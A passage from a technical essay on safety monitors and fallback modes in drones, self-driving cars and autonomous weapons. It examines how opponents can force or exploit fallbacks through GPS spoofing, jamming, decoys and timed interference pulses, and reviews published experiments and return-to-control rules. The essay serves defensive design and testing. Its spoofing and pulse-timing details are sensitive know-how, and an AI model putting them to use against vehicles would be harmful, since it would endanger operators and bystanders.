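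The Phantoms and the Bebop accepted whatever signal came back, including a false one. A Phantom then corrected for a drift that existed only in the false signal, which moved it away from its real position. The Bebop tried to return to a route it hadn't left. The researchers could exploit both fallbacks because the designers had planned for gaps in reception but not for someone supplying a false signal during one.

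The Solo, by contrast, stops using satellite navigation once its fallback starts, so false signals can no longer steer it. The researchers therefore had to lead it away without triggering the fallback. They could do so because the Solo tolerates brief disagreements between its satellite receiver and its motion sensors.

All four models moved in roughly the direction the researchers intended. The error was under 20 degrees for the Phantom 3, 3 degrees for the Phantom 4, 10 degrees for the Bebop and 9 degrees for the Solo. The Solo figure comes from a simulation of its flight software.

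The Solo's fallback is the best of the three against being led away, but it doesn't suit every drone. It leaves the drone hovering until the pilot intervenes, which the pilot can't do if the opponent has also jammed the remote control. It also holds only the drone's altitude, so the wind can carry the drone sideways. An opponent who wants a stationary or helpless drone would therefore gain by triggering it. Before choosing a fallback, the designer has to decide whether it is worse for the drone to be led away or to be left in that state.

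The designer also can't simply remove the Solo's tolerance. Noh and colleagues explain that satellite signals bounce off tall buildings and cause many false alarms. A drone that entered its fallback at the first alarm would resist this attack but keep breaking off normal flights in cities. The researchers relied on this trade-off, since terrorists also need their drones to finish the mission.

The Phantom 4 was harder to spoof than the Phantom 3 because it also used GLONASS, Russia's satellite system. It stayed in its fallback when the researchers sent only a false GPS signal, and accepted that signal only after they disrupted GLONASS as well.

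The method requires a lot of preparation. Noh and colleagues assumed that the defender could locate the drone, identify its model, block its remote control and look up a strategy worked out in advance for that model. They tested only four models, all now old. For legitimate drones, they recommend a ground-based traffic service that takes control if a drone's observed path diverges from the route its operator registered. This check doesn't depend on the drone's own receiver.

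### How much control an opponent needs

Three years later, in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) tried to steer newer DJI and Autel drones inside a closed chamber using only false satellite signals. The drones were still vulnerable, but to take full control without crashing them, the researchers had to adjust the signals carefully in real time. Other sensors on a modern drone, such as cameras, can also complicate the attack.

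This is reassuring only if the opponent needs full control, and an opponent can make a drone miss a refinery without steering it precisely. In the Baltic, Russia has been diverting Ukrainian strike drones with a much cruder method. ERR's *The Telegraph*, an Estonian broadcaster's summary of a British newspaper report from May 2026, describes transmitters in Kaliningrad that drown out the real satellite signals and then supply false ones. The false signals place the drones deeper inside Russia than they are, so they turn west towards NATO countries.

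Lithuania counted 36 of these transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 kilometres, according to Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026). In November, Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reported that large-scale jamming along NATO's borders was still affecting the drones' flight paths. Ukraine has its own system for jamming and spoofing satellite navigation, Lima, which RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026) presents as a defence against Russian attacks.

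The diverted drones show that a state can now block satellite navigation or make it unreliable across a whole region. A vehicle that responds by landing or turning back would do so anywhere in that region. The drones themselves seem to have kept flying on false positions, so they aren't examples of a forced fallback.

The obvious remedy is to make that condition less serious. Russia's Geran attack drones can now compare the terrain below with stored map images (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*), and Ukraine also has drones that navigate by camera. A drone with a second way to navigate needs no fallback when it loses the satellite signal, provided its designer also changes the monitor, which may otherwise treat the loss as an emergency. *SemperFi*, by Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, combines the fail-safe that most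 drones already have with a module that looks for the genuine satellite signal underneath the counterfeit one, so that the fail-safe helps the drone recover its true position.

Civil drones have fewer options. Authenticated satellite signals remain largely unavailable to them, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). Antennas that filter out false signals exist, but an expert quoted by ERR says they are still expensive.

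The most famous alleged case of an opponent exploiting a drone's return home is unproven. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An unnamed Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had cut its communication links and altered its GPS position so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. US officials blamed a malfunction, though Defense One's *Iran claims it hijacked RQ-170 by GPS tampering* (2011) reports that Western experts found the claim plausible. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted it. Schneier (2011), in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*, found neither account satisfying, because a simple malfunction didn't explain well why the drone's fail-safes had apparently not brought it home, and a takeover would have meant a serious failure of security design.

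### Choosing among several fallbacks at random

If an opponent benefits from knowing the fallback, the designer could verify several and have the vehicle pick one at random. A small game shows what this is worth. The vehicle loses 10 if the opponent has prepared for the fallback it picks and 2 if not, and the opponent can prepare for only one. If there is a single known fallback, the opponent prepares for it and the loss is 10. If there are two and the vehicle picks each half the time, the average loss is

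½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6.

With n equally good fallbacks, the loss is 2 + 8/n, so a third fallback lowers it to about 4.7 and a fourth to 4. Most of the benefit comes from adding the second.

The designer will rarely find two equally good fallbacks, though. Suppose the second is worse than the first by x in every case. Many fallbacks will also have innocent causes, and then picking the worse one achieves nothing. Let s be the share of fallbacks that an opponent forces, and assume that an innocent one costs as much as one for which the opponent prepared wrongly. The average losses are

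- 2 + 8s if the vehicle always uses the better fallback,
- 2 + 4s + x/2 if it picks each half the time.

Random choice is better only if x is less than 8s. If an opponent forces one in ten fallbacks, the second fallback must be less than 0.8 worse than the first on this scale. A delivery company would seldom meet that condition, but an army whose drones face interference on every flight might meet it easily.

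The game also leaves out several things that favour the opponent. If there are two landing sites and the opponent can wait at both, the loss is back to 10. If the opponent can trigger the fallback repeatedly and needs to guess right only once, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding within three attempts.

The vehicle may also have only one option left by the time the monitor acts. The heavy vehicle from the first example needs 50 metres to brake from 10 metres per second. Suppose it could steer around an obstacle from as close as 30 metres. An opponent who creates an obstacle 40 metres ahead knows that the vehicle will steer, because it can no longer brake in time. To keep both options open, the monitor would have to hand over control before the obstacle is within 50 metres, which makes the fallback easier to trigger.

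### Who needs the fallback to be predictable

Unpredictability also affects the vehicle's own side. Scharre argues that people can control an autonomous system effectively only if they can predict how it will behave where they are using it, including when it will fail. Soldiers nearby need to know which way a vehicle will move, and air traffic controllers need to know so they can keep other aircraft out of its way. For cars, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats predictability as a way to make an automated vehicle more controllable.

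Certifiers would have to examine every fallback, and every combination of fallbacks if several vehicles fly together. Four drones with three fallbacks each have 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and none of them can be allowed to end in a collision.

A designer can partly address this by publishing the set of permitted fallbacks and keeping only the choice among them secret. For example, controllers might know that a drone without a link will fly to one of three holding points, and keep all three clear. This reserves three times as much airspace, but the drone will go only where controllers expect it might. The operator could also load a secret sequence of choices before the mission and share it with friendly forces so they know which point the drone will use, although a captured drone might reveal the sequence.

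This works when the decision is where to wait or land and the people affected have minutes to adapt. It's a poor idea for a manoeuvre that lasts two seconds, because the driver behind a self-driving car can't prepare for several different emergency responses and might guess wrong, just as the opponent might.

### Withdrawing only what the evidence no longer supports

Every fallback in the table immediately suspends or ends the mission. A graded fallback preserves more of it. *Re-imagining ISO 26262* distinguishes three levels for cars. A fail-safe system stops. A fail-degraded system continues within tighter limits, for instance by slowing down and pulling over to the shoulder. A fail-operational system has enough duplicate or alternative equipment to continue at full performance.

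For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests lowering speed, restricting the workspace, requiring constant supervision or disabling a skill that depends on a particular sensor. This last idea ties each function to the evidence it needs. The following table applies it to an imaginary armed patrol drone:

| Evidence that fails | What the drone stops doing | What it can still do |
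| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite position | Flying close to borders and no-fly zones | Patrol further inside its area, using cameras and motion sensors |
| Control link | Accepting new tasks, including new targets | Patrol its approved route |
| Target identification | Engaging targets | Patrol, observe and report |
| All sources of position | Patrolling | Make a controlled descent |

An opponent who confuses the drone's target identification prevents an attack, but the drone keeps watching and reporting. To stop that too, the opponent has to defeat something else. If the drone instead went home whenever any of the four failed, the opponent could stop the attack, the watching and the reporting by defeating only the easiest one.

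Graded fallbacks have drawbacks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that a degraded mode needs an explicit limit on what the robot may do, because it isn't normal operation with slightly worse performance. Designers have to verify each mode. Four functions that can each be on or off give 16 combinations, so they would probably verify a few and have the system switch to the closest one that relies only on functions that still work. A slower mode can also help the opponent, because a car that drops to walking pace is easy to catch on foot.

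The monitor must also work out which evidence has failed, and it can't do this when two position sensors conflict. It then has to withdraw every function that depends on either sensor being right, unless a safety filter can find commands that are safe whichever sensor is right. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) applies such a filter to a real drone without assuming that any particular sensor is trustworthy. When sensor data was falsified in the hardware tests, the drone flew safely only with the filter.

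Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review two approaches for self-driving cars in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*. A reactive planner switches to a prepared response once it detects a problem. A proactive planner prepares for several possibilities at once and chooses among them only when it knows more. In their example, where another car might cut in, the reactive planner makes a conservative stop once it detects the manoeuvre, while the proactive planner follows a path from which it can respond safely whether or not the other car cuts in.

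Zheng and colleagues find that researchers increasingly plan ahead for the behaviour of other road users, but mostly handle internal faults, such as a failed sensor, with fail-safes that react after the fault occurs. An opponent who makes a sensor appear to fail may therefore trigger a cruder response than one who drives aggressively. Planning ahead for the loss of a sensor, by keeping to routes the car could still drive without that sensor, would reduce the opponent's advantage.

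### Checking whether the mission can still succeed

A vehicle can remain safe in every mode and still fail at its task. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extend the monitor's check to cover mission failure. In their simulation, a car must pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a fixed fuel budget. Before the car executes a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects the command if it would make the car unsafe or the rest of the mission impossible.

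The researchers gave the car faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, and ran each design 108 times:

| Design | Missions completed | Runs with a mission fault detected | Average fallbacks per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Monitor that checks only the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Monitor that predicts safety and mission feasibility | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

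The Simplex monitor missed every mission fault because its definition of safety did not include the mission. A monitor that checked only the current state found some faults, usually too late, and repeatedly activated the fallback without increasing the number of missions completed. The new monitor did better because it predicted ahead. In a smaller test of a learned controller, with 36 runs per design, it raised the controller's success rate from 28% to 75%.

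The monitor couldn't rescue the car once it was in trouble. In all 30 failed runs, the fallback activated but was insufficient, and in 24 of them the car also failed on driving safety. The fallback kept the car in its lane and slowed it down, which was often not enough in heavy traffic. A more capable fallback could have helped in all of these runs, while a better monitor would have helped in some.

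Tsai and Hariri simulated faults but no opponent. An opponent could use the mission check as another trigger, since blocking a required checkpoint makes the mission infeasible without endangering the car. It would be safer to replan when the mission check fails and keep the fallback for physical danger. Predicting whether the mission is still feasible could also help in choosing a fallback. If a drone has ten minutes of battery to spare, the monitor can calculate that three forced holds of four minutes each would end the mission, and switch to another response before the third.

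### Why not just shoot it down?

Jamming a vehicle is often just a way of forcing its fallback, and an opponent who can keep the jammer running may even turn an area into a sanctuary that the drones can't enter. The opponent could also shoot the vehicle, and whether that is a better option than triggering the fallback depends on cost, attribution and scale.

An object beside the road that triggers a vehicle's fallback costs almost nothing. A missile may cost more than the drone it destroys, and cheap weapons have to be fired from close by. Noh and colleagues put the range of a net gun at about 100 metres, and estimate that a team could take several minutes to get that close at a large airport. An opponent who wants to steal the cargo or study the technology also gains far more from a drone that lands itself than from wreckage.

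A car that has stopped for a cardboard box looks like it has a software problem, whereas bullet holes in a wreck are evidence of an attack. Radio interference is easier to trace. Defense News reports that researchers from Poland and the United States traced Baltic interference over the past year to two coastal sites in Kaliningrad. But Russia has so far faced few consequences from being identified. By late May, diverted drones had hit an oil depot in Latvia and a NATO jet had shot one down over Estonia, but no member had invoked the alliance's mutual defence clause. The drones were Ukrainian, which also shifts some of the blame away from Russia.

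Forcing fallbacks also scales better than destroying vehicles one missile at a time, because a transmitter affects every receiver within range, and a weakness in one vehicle's fallback is present in every vehicle with the same software. Scharre warns more generally that a flaw shared by all copies of an autonomous weapon could make large numbers of them fail at the same time.

The objection holds for some vehicles, such as cheap one-way attack drones, which defenders will shoot at once they are in range, whatever their fallback is. It is weakest when the vehicle is worth capturing, when it is in a city where nobody can shoot, or when the opponent doesn't want to be seen attacking.

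A designer can also use the comparison to decide when to stop improving the fallback. Suppose, with invented values, that shooting a drone down is worth 50 to the opponent and takes resources worth 30, a net gain of 20. Forcing it to land and taking it is worth 80 and takes resources worth 10, a net gain of 70. If the drone instead returns to a guarded site, forcing the fallback might be worth only 25 for the interrupted mission, and the net gain falls to 15. The opponent would now rather shoot. Improving the fallback further wouldn't reduce the opponent's best gain of 20, so the designer should next work on making the drone harder to hit.

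## Setting the rule for returning control

After a fallback, the monitor needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. An opponent can make the system switch back and forth if the monitor returns control too readily, but if it waits too long, a half-second disturbance can keep the primary controller from resuming control for minutes.

### Chattering at a single threshold

Suppose a drone must keep its distance from a wall, and its destination is on the other side. The primary controller flies towards the wall at 1 metre per second, the fallback backs away at the same speed, and the monitor checks the distance ten times a second. With a single threshold at 20 metres, the fallback takes over when the drone is at 19.95 metres. One cycle later the drone is at 20.05 metres, so the monitor returns control, and one cycle after that it is back at 19.95. Control keeps switching ten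 times a second, and the drone makes no progress towards its destination.

Hysteresis means setting a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. If the fallback still takes over at 20 metres but the monitor waits for 22 metres before returning control, the drone needs about two seconds to back away and two more to come back, so it switches once every two seconds, a twentieth as often as before. The gap has to be wider than the sensor noise, or noise alone can carry the reading across both thresholds.

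Mehmood and colleagues built hysteresis into their design for groups of robots. Their rule returns control only when h, the measure of how far a robot is inside the recoverable set, exceeds m times the takeover threshold, where m is greater than 1. The robot then can't need the fallback again for at least m cycles, even if its neighbours behave as badly as possible. With m = 20 and ten cycles a second, that would be two seconds. In a 50-second simulation, 15 flocking robots spent an average of 2.47% of the time in the fallback.

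Their simulated power network did less well. The primary controller let the voltage rise towards its limit, the fallback lowered it, and control went back to the primary controller, with a sudden change in voltage at each switch. Hysteresis slows this cycle but doesn't stop it while the primary controller keeps heading for the boundary. An opponent can also drive the cycle. If the obstacle is a second drone instead of a wall, its pilot can keep the switching going despite a 2 metre hysteresis gap by flying 2 metres forward and back.

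### Two stable controllers that become unstable together

Chattering wears out actuators, and fast switching can also make a system unstable, even when each controller it switches between is stable. Control engineers have long known this, as *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) points out.

In an invented example, a vehicle has two errors, x and y, which might be its sideways offset and heading error. In each step, controller A replaces x with 2y and sets y to zero, while controller B replaces y with 2x and sets x to zero. The table lists (x, y) after each step.

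| Step | A throughout | B throughout | A and B in turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (8, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 16) |

Either controller removes both errors within two steps if nothing interrupts it, though one error grows along the way. Switching after every step interrupts each controller just after the error has grown, and the other controller then doubles it again. If each controller keeps control for two steps, both errors disappear. An opponent who can decide when the fallback starts can look for the timing that makes the error keep growing.

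Because the monitor repeats its check every cycle, the Simplex safety guarantee holds even under fast switching, provided the fallback can start from any recoverable state. But the guarantee covers only what the designer included in the safe set. A drone can swing more and more widely around its route without hitting anything, reaching the trigger boundary more often as the swings widen.

### The average dwell-time condition

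The dwell time is how long a system stays in one mode before it may switch again. The simplest way to prevent harmful switching is to require a fixed minimum. Hespanha and Morse proved that a limit on the average is enough, so the system may sometimes switch faster. They require the number of switches N between any two times s and t to satisfy

N ≤ N₀ + (t − s)/τ.

Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, which they call the chatter bound, allows for occasional bursts.

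To see how large τ has to be, give each controller a stability measure V, a number that is zero when the vehicle is where it should be and larger the further off it is. (Engineers call this a Lyapunov function.) While a controller is in charge, its V decays at rate λ or faster. A switch replaces one controller's V with the other's, which may be larger by a factor of at most μ. After a time T with N switches,

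V(T) ≤ μᴺ e^(−λT) V(0).

The decay outweighs the growth if

τ > ln μ / λ.

(Here λ is a rate of decay, not the safety margin it denoted earlier.) Hespanha and Morse proved that a sufficient τ exists but did not give this formula. *Stability of switched linear hyperbolic systems by Lyapunov techniques* (2013) gives a condition of the same form, with an extra term that can be zero, for systems governed by certain partial differential equations.

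With μ = 2 and λ = 0.5 per second, the average dwell time must exceed 1.39 seconds. If the system switches every second, the upper bound on V grows by a factor of 2e^(−0.5) ≈ 1.21 per switch and is almost seven times larger after ten switches. If it switches every two seconds, the bound shrinks by about a quarter with each switch.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the vehicle's errors may not be growing even when the calculated bound on them is. The threshold depends on the measures the designer finds, so a system that fails the condition with one pair of measures may pass it with another. If one measure works for both controllers, μ is 1 and ln μ is 0, so the formula sets no limit on switching. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) is about computing the threshold.

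The guarantee is useful against an opponent because it holds for every pattern of switches within the limit, including the worst one the opponent could choose. The designer still needs to consider the chatter bound, because a burst of five extra switches with μ = 2 can raise the bound on V by a factor of 32, and the vehicle needs enough room for that increase.

Designers also can't replace a fixed minimum dwell time with an average one of the same length. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a value guarantees stability as a fixed minimum but not as an average. The conditions get stricter if the readings or the switch itself arrive late. The stability result in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* (Vu and Morgansen) requires upper limits on the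 delays as well as a lower limit on the average dwell time.

The larger difficulty is that the formula requires a decay rate for both controllers, and a designer will rarely have one for a primary controller that is a neural network they can't verify. Without that rate, 1.39 seconds, or any other figure from the tests, is only an estimate.

Requiring a minimum time in each mode can also be dangerous. Hespanha and Morse warn that if a supervisor must keep an unsuitable controller in charge for a fixed time, a nonlinear system may go out of control before that time ends. Runtime assurance can therefore impose a wait only on the return to the primary controller, because the switch to the backup has to be immediate.

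As an alternative, Hespanha and Morse studied hysteresis, in which a system switches controllers only when another controller's performance score is better by a set proportion. A larger proportion gives a longer average dwell time. Under their assumptions, stronger noise and disturbances allow a larger burst of switches but not a faster long-run rate. Their supervisor chooses controllers by performance and doesn't check a safety boundary, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to a safety monitor.

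### What a hold time costs

A hold time keeps the fallback in charge for a set period after the danger has passed. Suppose an opponent causes a disturbance lasting 0.5 seconds every 30 seconds. The hold begins when the disturbance ends, and a new disturbance restarts it. The share of time in the fallback is then

(0.5 + hold time) / 30,

up to a maximum of 100%. The last column shows how much of the time the opponent would have to interfere to keep the system in the fallback permanently, by timing each disturbance to arrive just as the hold runs out.

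| Hold time | Time in fallback, with a disturbance every 30 s | Interference needed for a permanent fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.7% | 100% of the time |
| 3 s | 12% | 14% of the time |
| 10 s | 35% | 4.8% of the time |
| 30 s | 100% | 1.6% of the time |

The hold that prevents chattering also makes each forced fallback last longer. With a 10-second hold, half a second of interference produces 10.5 seconds of fallback, so the opponent needs only 1/21 as much effort per minute of stoppage as without the hold.

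Stability alone seldom justifies such a long hold. The fallback must take over without delay, so an opponent may force it again the instant control returns. Each round then contains two switches and lasts at least as long as the hold, so an average dwell time of 1.39 seconds requires a hold of about 2.8 seconds. A designer who wants 30 seconds needs another reason, such as doubt that the danger has passed.

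### Oktenli's rule for weapons

That doubt matters most when the system is armed. In August 2026, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed a rule for autonomous weapons in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. It loses its data link and satellite positioning, and smoke or decoys obscure its view, so its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or a target track holds steady for a few seconds. If the rule for restoring permission is just the reverse of the rule for withdrawing it, the weapon regains full permission as soon as one reading crosses a threshold.

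An opponent could therefore use a brief clean interval to influence when the weapon may fire. Earlier sections dealt with opponents who want the fallback to happen. Here, an opponent or bad luck ends the fallback too early, and the weapon could attack the wrong target.

Oktenli's principle is to contract permission immediately and restore it deliberately. He sets out a process:

1. For each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking, the developers define in advance what evidence must hold.
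2. Permission ends at once when mandatory evidence fails. It returns only when valid evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these.
3. The restored permission applies only to the evidence that earned it. If the target track, position solution, software model or another relevant input changes before the weapon acts, the permission lapses.
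4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself, for instance with pulses of interference.

He gives no universal waiting time because he expects a short-range defence against a mass attack to need a different recovery rule from a munition flying near civilians. The article is a policy proposal and reports no tests.

Persistence protects against random errors better than against deception. If each reading has a 10% chance of looking clean by accident and the errors are independent, five in a row will all look clean by accident once in 100,000 tries. But an opponent who controls the sensor can supply all five, so persistence only forces them to keep up the deception for longer. Confirmation from a separate channel is harder to defeat because the opponent has to corrupt that channel too.

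The third step needs a more precise definition before anyone can build it. Oktenli lists the sensor frame among the inputs whose change should cancel a permission. A camera delivers a new frame many times a second, so this rule, taken literally, would cancel every permission almost at once. Designers would have to specify which changes matter, such as a break in the target track, and an opponent would then try to cause those changes.

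### The sanctuary objection

Oktenli acknowledges that if jamming narrows what a weapon may do, an enemy can jam continuously to create a sanctuary where the weapon never attacks.

He replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors and communications, and that a weapon with full permission to attack but poor evidence hasn't overcome the jamming, because it is attacking without knowing enough. He wants designers to prepare a graded fallback instead, a degraded mode in which the weapon can still navigate, track or pass on data. It might also keep permission to attack certain kinds of targets if several independent onboard sensors agree.

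The reply is a good argument against leaving permissions unchanged, but it doesn't remove the sanctuary. An enemy who only wants to avoid being hit succeeds whenever the weapon can't attack, even if it navigates well. A loitering munition's mission is to attack, and its fuel or battery limits how long it can wait. Onboard sensors help only if the enemy can't defeat them with smoke and decoys. New operator input has to arrive over a link the enemy may be jamming.

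Oktenli also notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. He worries that pulses could restore permission too early. Under his rule, pulses could also keep permission from ever returning, because each one interrupts the required period of good evidence. If that period is 10 seconds, the enemy would need to transmit only about 5% of the time, as in the table above. A slow recovery rule therefore lets the enemy maintain the sanctuary with less transmission, a drawback his article does not examine.

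Whether a slow rule for returning control is worth the delay depends on the system. A surveillance drone that resumes work too early wastes some battery, but nobody can call back a warhead once it has been launched. A slow rule is therefore much easier to justify for the decision to attack than for anything else the system does.

### Experiments with interference that comes and goes

Experiments with intermittent or moving interference suggest that reducing the effects of switching helps. None of them tests Oktenli's rule, and the three systems differ considerably from one another.

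In *Communications-Aware NMPC for Multi-Rotor Aerial Relay Networks Under Jamming Interference*, Silano, Bonilla Licea and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that relays data between a ground station and a second drone inspecting a power-line tower. A jammer on the ground alternated between five seconds of jamming and five seconds of silence. The relay's position and tilt both affect its signal, so a controller could easily move the relay toward a better position during each silent period and leave it badly placed when the jamming resumed.

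Their controller plans as if the jammer could be active at every step, so the relay flew almost the same path as under constant jamming. The paths stayed within 20 centimetres of each other for an ordinary drone and 5 centimetres for one with tilted propellers. When the researchers shortened the cycle to 200 milliseconds, the paths stayed within 4 centimetres, and average data capacity was 60% higher than under constant jamming because the relay was already in place to use each silent interval. The controller never had to decide whether the danger had passed, so the jammer could not exploit that decision.

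Steady flight did not always mean a good connection. The ordinary drone's capacity collapsed after about 30 seconds of jamming, because it has to tilt to move sideways, which turns its antenna away. The controller also needs to locate the jammer, and when this took ten seconds instead of two, the lowest capacity fell by almost two thirds. Silano and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real drones. They plan to make more use of the silent periods, which might give an opponent something to exploit again.

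An opponent can also switch an attack from one sensor to another. In *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation*, Huisman, Murguia and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that automatically follows another, using its own sensors and data the leading car sends by radio. They ran four versions of the same controller in parallel. All four compute identical commands when the data is correct, but each relies on a different one of four vulnerable inputs. The system ignores any version that disagrees with the other three.

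When the attacker moves on to another input, the version that received false data still has a wrong internal state. The system corrects that state from a healthy version before using the affected version again. In the simulation, the attacker launched five attacks across the four inputs in less than ten seconds, and the car followed its leader as it would have without them. The method does not require a minimum time between the attacker's moves.

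The system sometimes returned to its healthy mode too early, when the false signal briefly matched the true one, but it left that mode again as soon as the commands diverged. The early return did no harm because all the versions agreed at that moment. A primary controller and a braking fallback would rarely agree like that.

The simulation had no sensor noise, but real readings never match exactly. Huisman and colleagues warn that small mismatches could cause extremely rapid switching and possibly instability. The designer would have to tolerate small differences, which leaves room for an attacker to falsify readings slightly. The method also assumes that the attacker corrupts only one of the four inputs at a time, and it requires the car to have three independent measurements of its distance and three of its speed.

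The third experiment used a real robot. Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, drove a small wheeled robot around a square one metre wide and interfered with its Wi-Fi for five seconds. They compared three ways of moving to another frequency band:

| Design | Average recovery time |
| --- | --- |
| One Wi-Fi connection, fixed detection threshold | 6.0 s |
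| One Wi-Fi connection, learned detector | 2.5 s |
| Two connections always open, learned detector | 0.14 s |

On average, the first design took longer to recover than the interference lasted. It had to disconnect, find the other network and log in again, and false alarms slowed it further. An opponent who repeated the interference every few seconds could probably keep the robot reconnecting indefinitely. Keeping both connections open makes each forced switch much less useful to the opponent. It also reduced the robot's typical path error to 0.60 centimetres, from 2.84 with the second design.

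The recovery times start when the system declares an attack, so they leave out the time needed to detect the interference, which was about 0.6 seconds for the fixed-threshold detector. The robot's real interruption was therefore longer. Barajas and colleagues write that the worst lap with two connections was better than the best lap with one, but by their own figures it was worse, with an error of 0.88 centimetres compared with 0.70. They tested a single robot and one simple kind of interference, and they acknowledge that a jammer able to follow the robot from band to band could defeat the design. A jammer that covered both bands at once would leave the robot with no working connection.

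### Choosing a return rule

Hysteresis and hold times are automatic. A designer can also leave the return to a person, or bring the primary controller back gradually.

| Return rule | What it prevents | How an opponent can respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hysteresis | Switching caused by noise or small movements | Move the danger, real or false, across the whole gap |
| Hold time | Rapid switching from any cause | Repeat a brief disturbance before each hold ends |
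| Fresh operator approval | An automatic return based on false data | Jam the link, or trigger more fallbacks than people can review |
| Gradual blending | Sudden changes in the command | Interrupt each transition before it finishes |

Hysteresis should usually be the first choice. It responds to how far the vehicle is from danger, so a vehicle that gets clear quickly also recovers quickly. It does little when the danger is the loss of a signal that is either present or absent, so a short hold is more useful in that case.

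Operator approval is the strongest check if the operator has information that the opponent can't falsify, such as data from a separate radar. If the operator sees only the vehicle's own corrupted data, approval adds little except delay. An opponent can also overload the operator. Suppose one person supervises ten drones and needs 20 seconds to review each case. An opponent who forces every drone into its fallback once a minute creates 200 seconds of work per minute, so most of the drones will stay in the fallback.

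With gradual blending, the vehicle receives a mixture of the two controllers' commands,

command = (1 − β) × fallback + β × primary,

and β rises from 0 to 1 over several seconds. The monitor can still set β back to 0 at any moment. Suppose the opponent causes half a second of disturbance every 10.5 seconds. A 10 second hold then gives the primary controller no time at all, while a 10 second blend gives it an average share of about 48%.

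A mixture of two safe commands isn't always safe. If the fallback would steer left around an obstacle and the primary controller would steer right, the average of the two commands steers straight into it, so the monitor has to check the blended command itself. The barrier constraint from the first section avoids this problem because it is linear in the command, so any mixture of two permitted commands also satisfies it.

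The right rule depends on what happens if control returns too early. A car that starts moving again too soon can brake again, as long as it is still in the recoverable set, so hysteresis and a hold of a few seconds are probably enough. A shot can't be undone, so it makes sense to require independent confirmation or operator approval before a weapon may fire again, even if this gives the opponent some sanctuary. The weapon can regain permission to navigate or observe much sooner.

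None of these rules stops the primary controller from driving the vehicle back to the same obstacle. The monitor could instead pass the locations of the last few fallbacks to the planner and return control only once the planner has a route that avoids them. An opponent would then have to find the vehicle again and create another danger on the new route.

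## Testing against an opponent and deciding whether to accept the system

Testers usually check a vehicle's safety by running it many times in varied conditions and counting the failures. This works well for estimating the risk of accidents, but it can make a system look much safer than it is if an opponent will choose the conditions it faces in use.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a vehicle completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.01. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. (A quick approximation for other test sizes is 3 divided by the number of trials.)

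That 1% holds only if conditions arise as they did in the trials. Suppose the vehicle always stops needlessly for a loose tarpaulin beside a narrow bend, and one random trial in 10,000 includes such a scene. A set of 300 trials has a 97% chance of not including such a scene, and a set of 3,000 has a 74% chance. An opponent who knows about the flaw can put a loose tarpaulin beside a narrow bend and stop the vehicle every time.

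The trials may not be independent. If testers run ten scenarios 30 times each, and each scenario nearly always gives the same result, they have in effect done ten trials. Ten trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 26%.

Random variation is still useful once a search has found a condition that forces the fallback. If the condition works in 24 of 30 repeats with small changes in timing and weather, its success rate is probably between 61% and 92%. The repeats have to be new runs, because a search tends to pick out conditions that succeeded partly by luck. If a team tries 100 conditions ten times each, and every one really works 20% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one will work five times or more. The team would then overestimate how well that condition works.

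### Writing down the claims and the inputs

A test against an opponent starts on paper, with one claim about safety and another about availability. For an uncrewed supply vehicle they might be:

- **Safety:** the vehicle never hits a person who comes into view at least 30 metres ahead, even if one sensor gives false readings.
- **Availability:** when one person on foot, without electronic equipment, tries to interfere, the primary controller stays in charge for at least 90% of every hour.

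The claims have to be separate because a single "success rate" would not show whether the designer had sacrificed one for the other. Each claim also has to describe the opponent, because no vehicle can keep moving against every opponent.

The team then lists everything the monitor relies on and who could influence it:

| Input | Who could influence it |
| --- | --- |
| Lidar distance | Anyone who can put an object near the road |
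| Camera image | The same people, or anyone who can cover the lens |
| Satellite position | Anyone with a suitable transmitter in range |
| Wheel speed | Someone who can get close enough to tamper with the sensor |
| Control link | Anyone who can jam it or break into the operator's network |
| Stored map and settings | Suppliers and maintenance staff |

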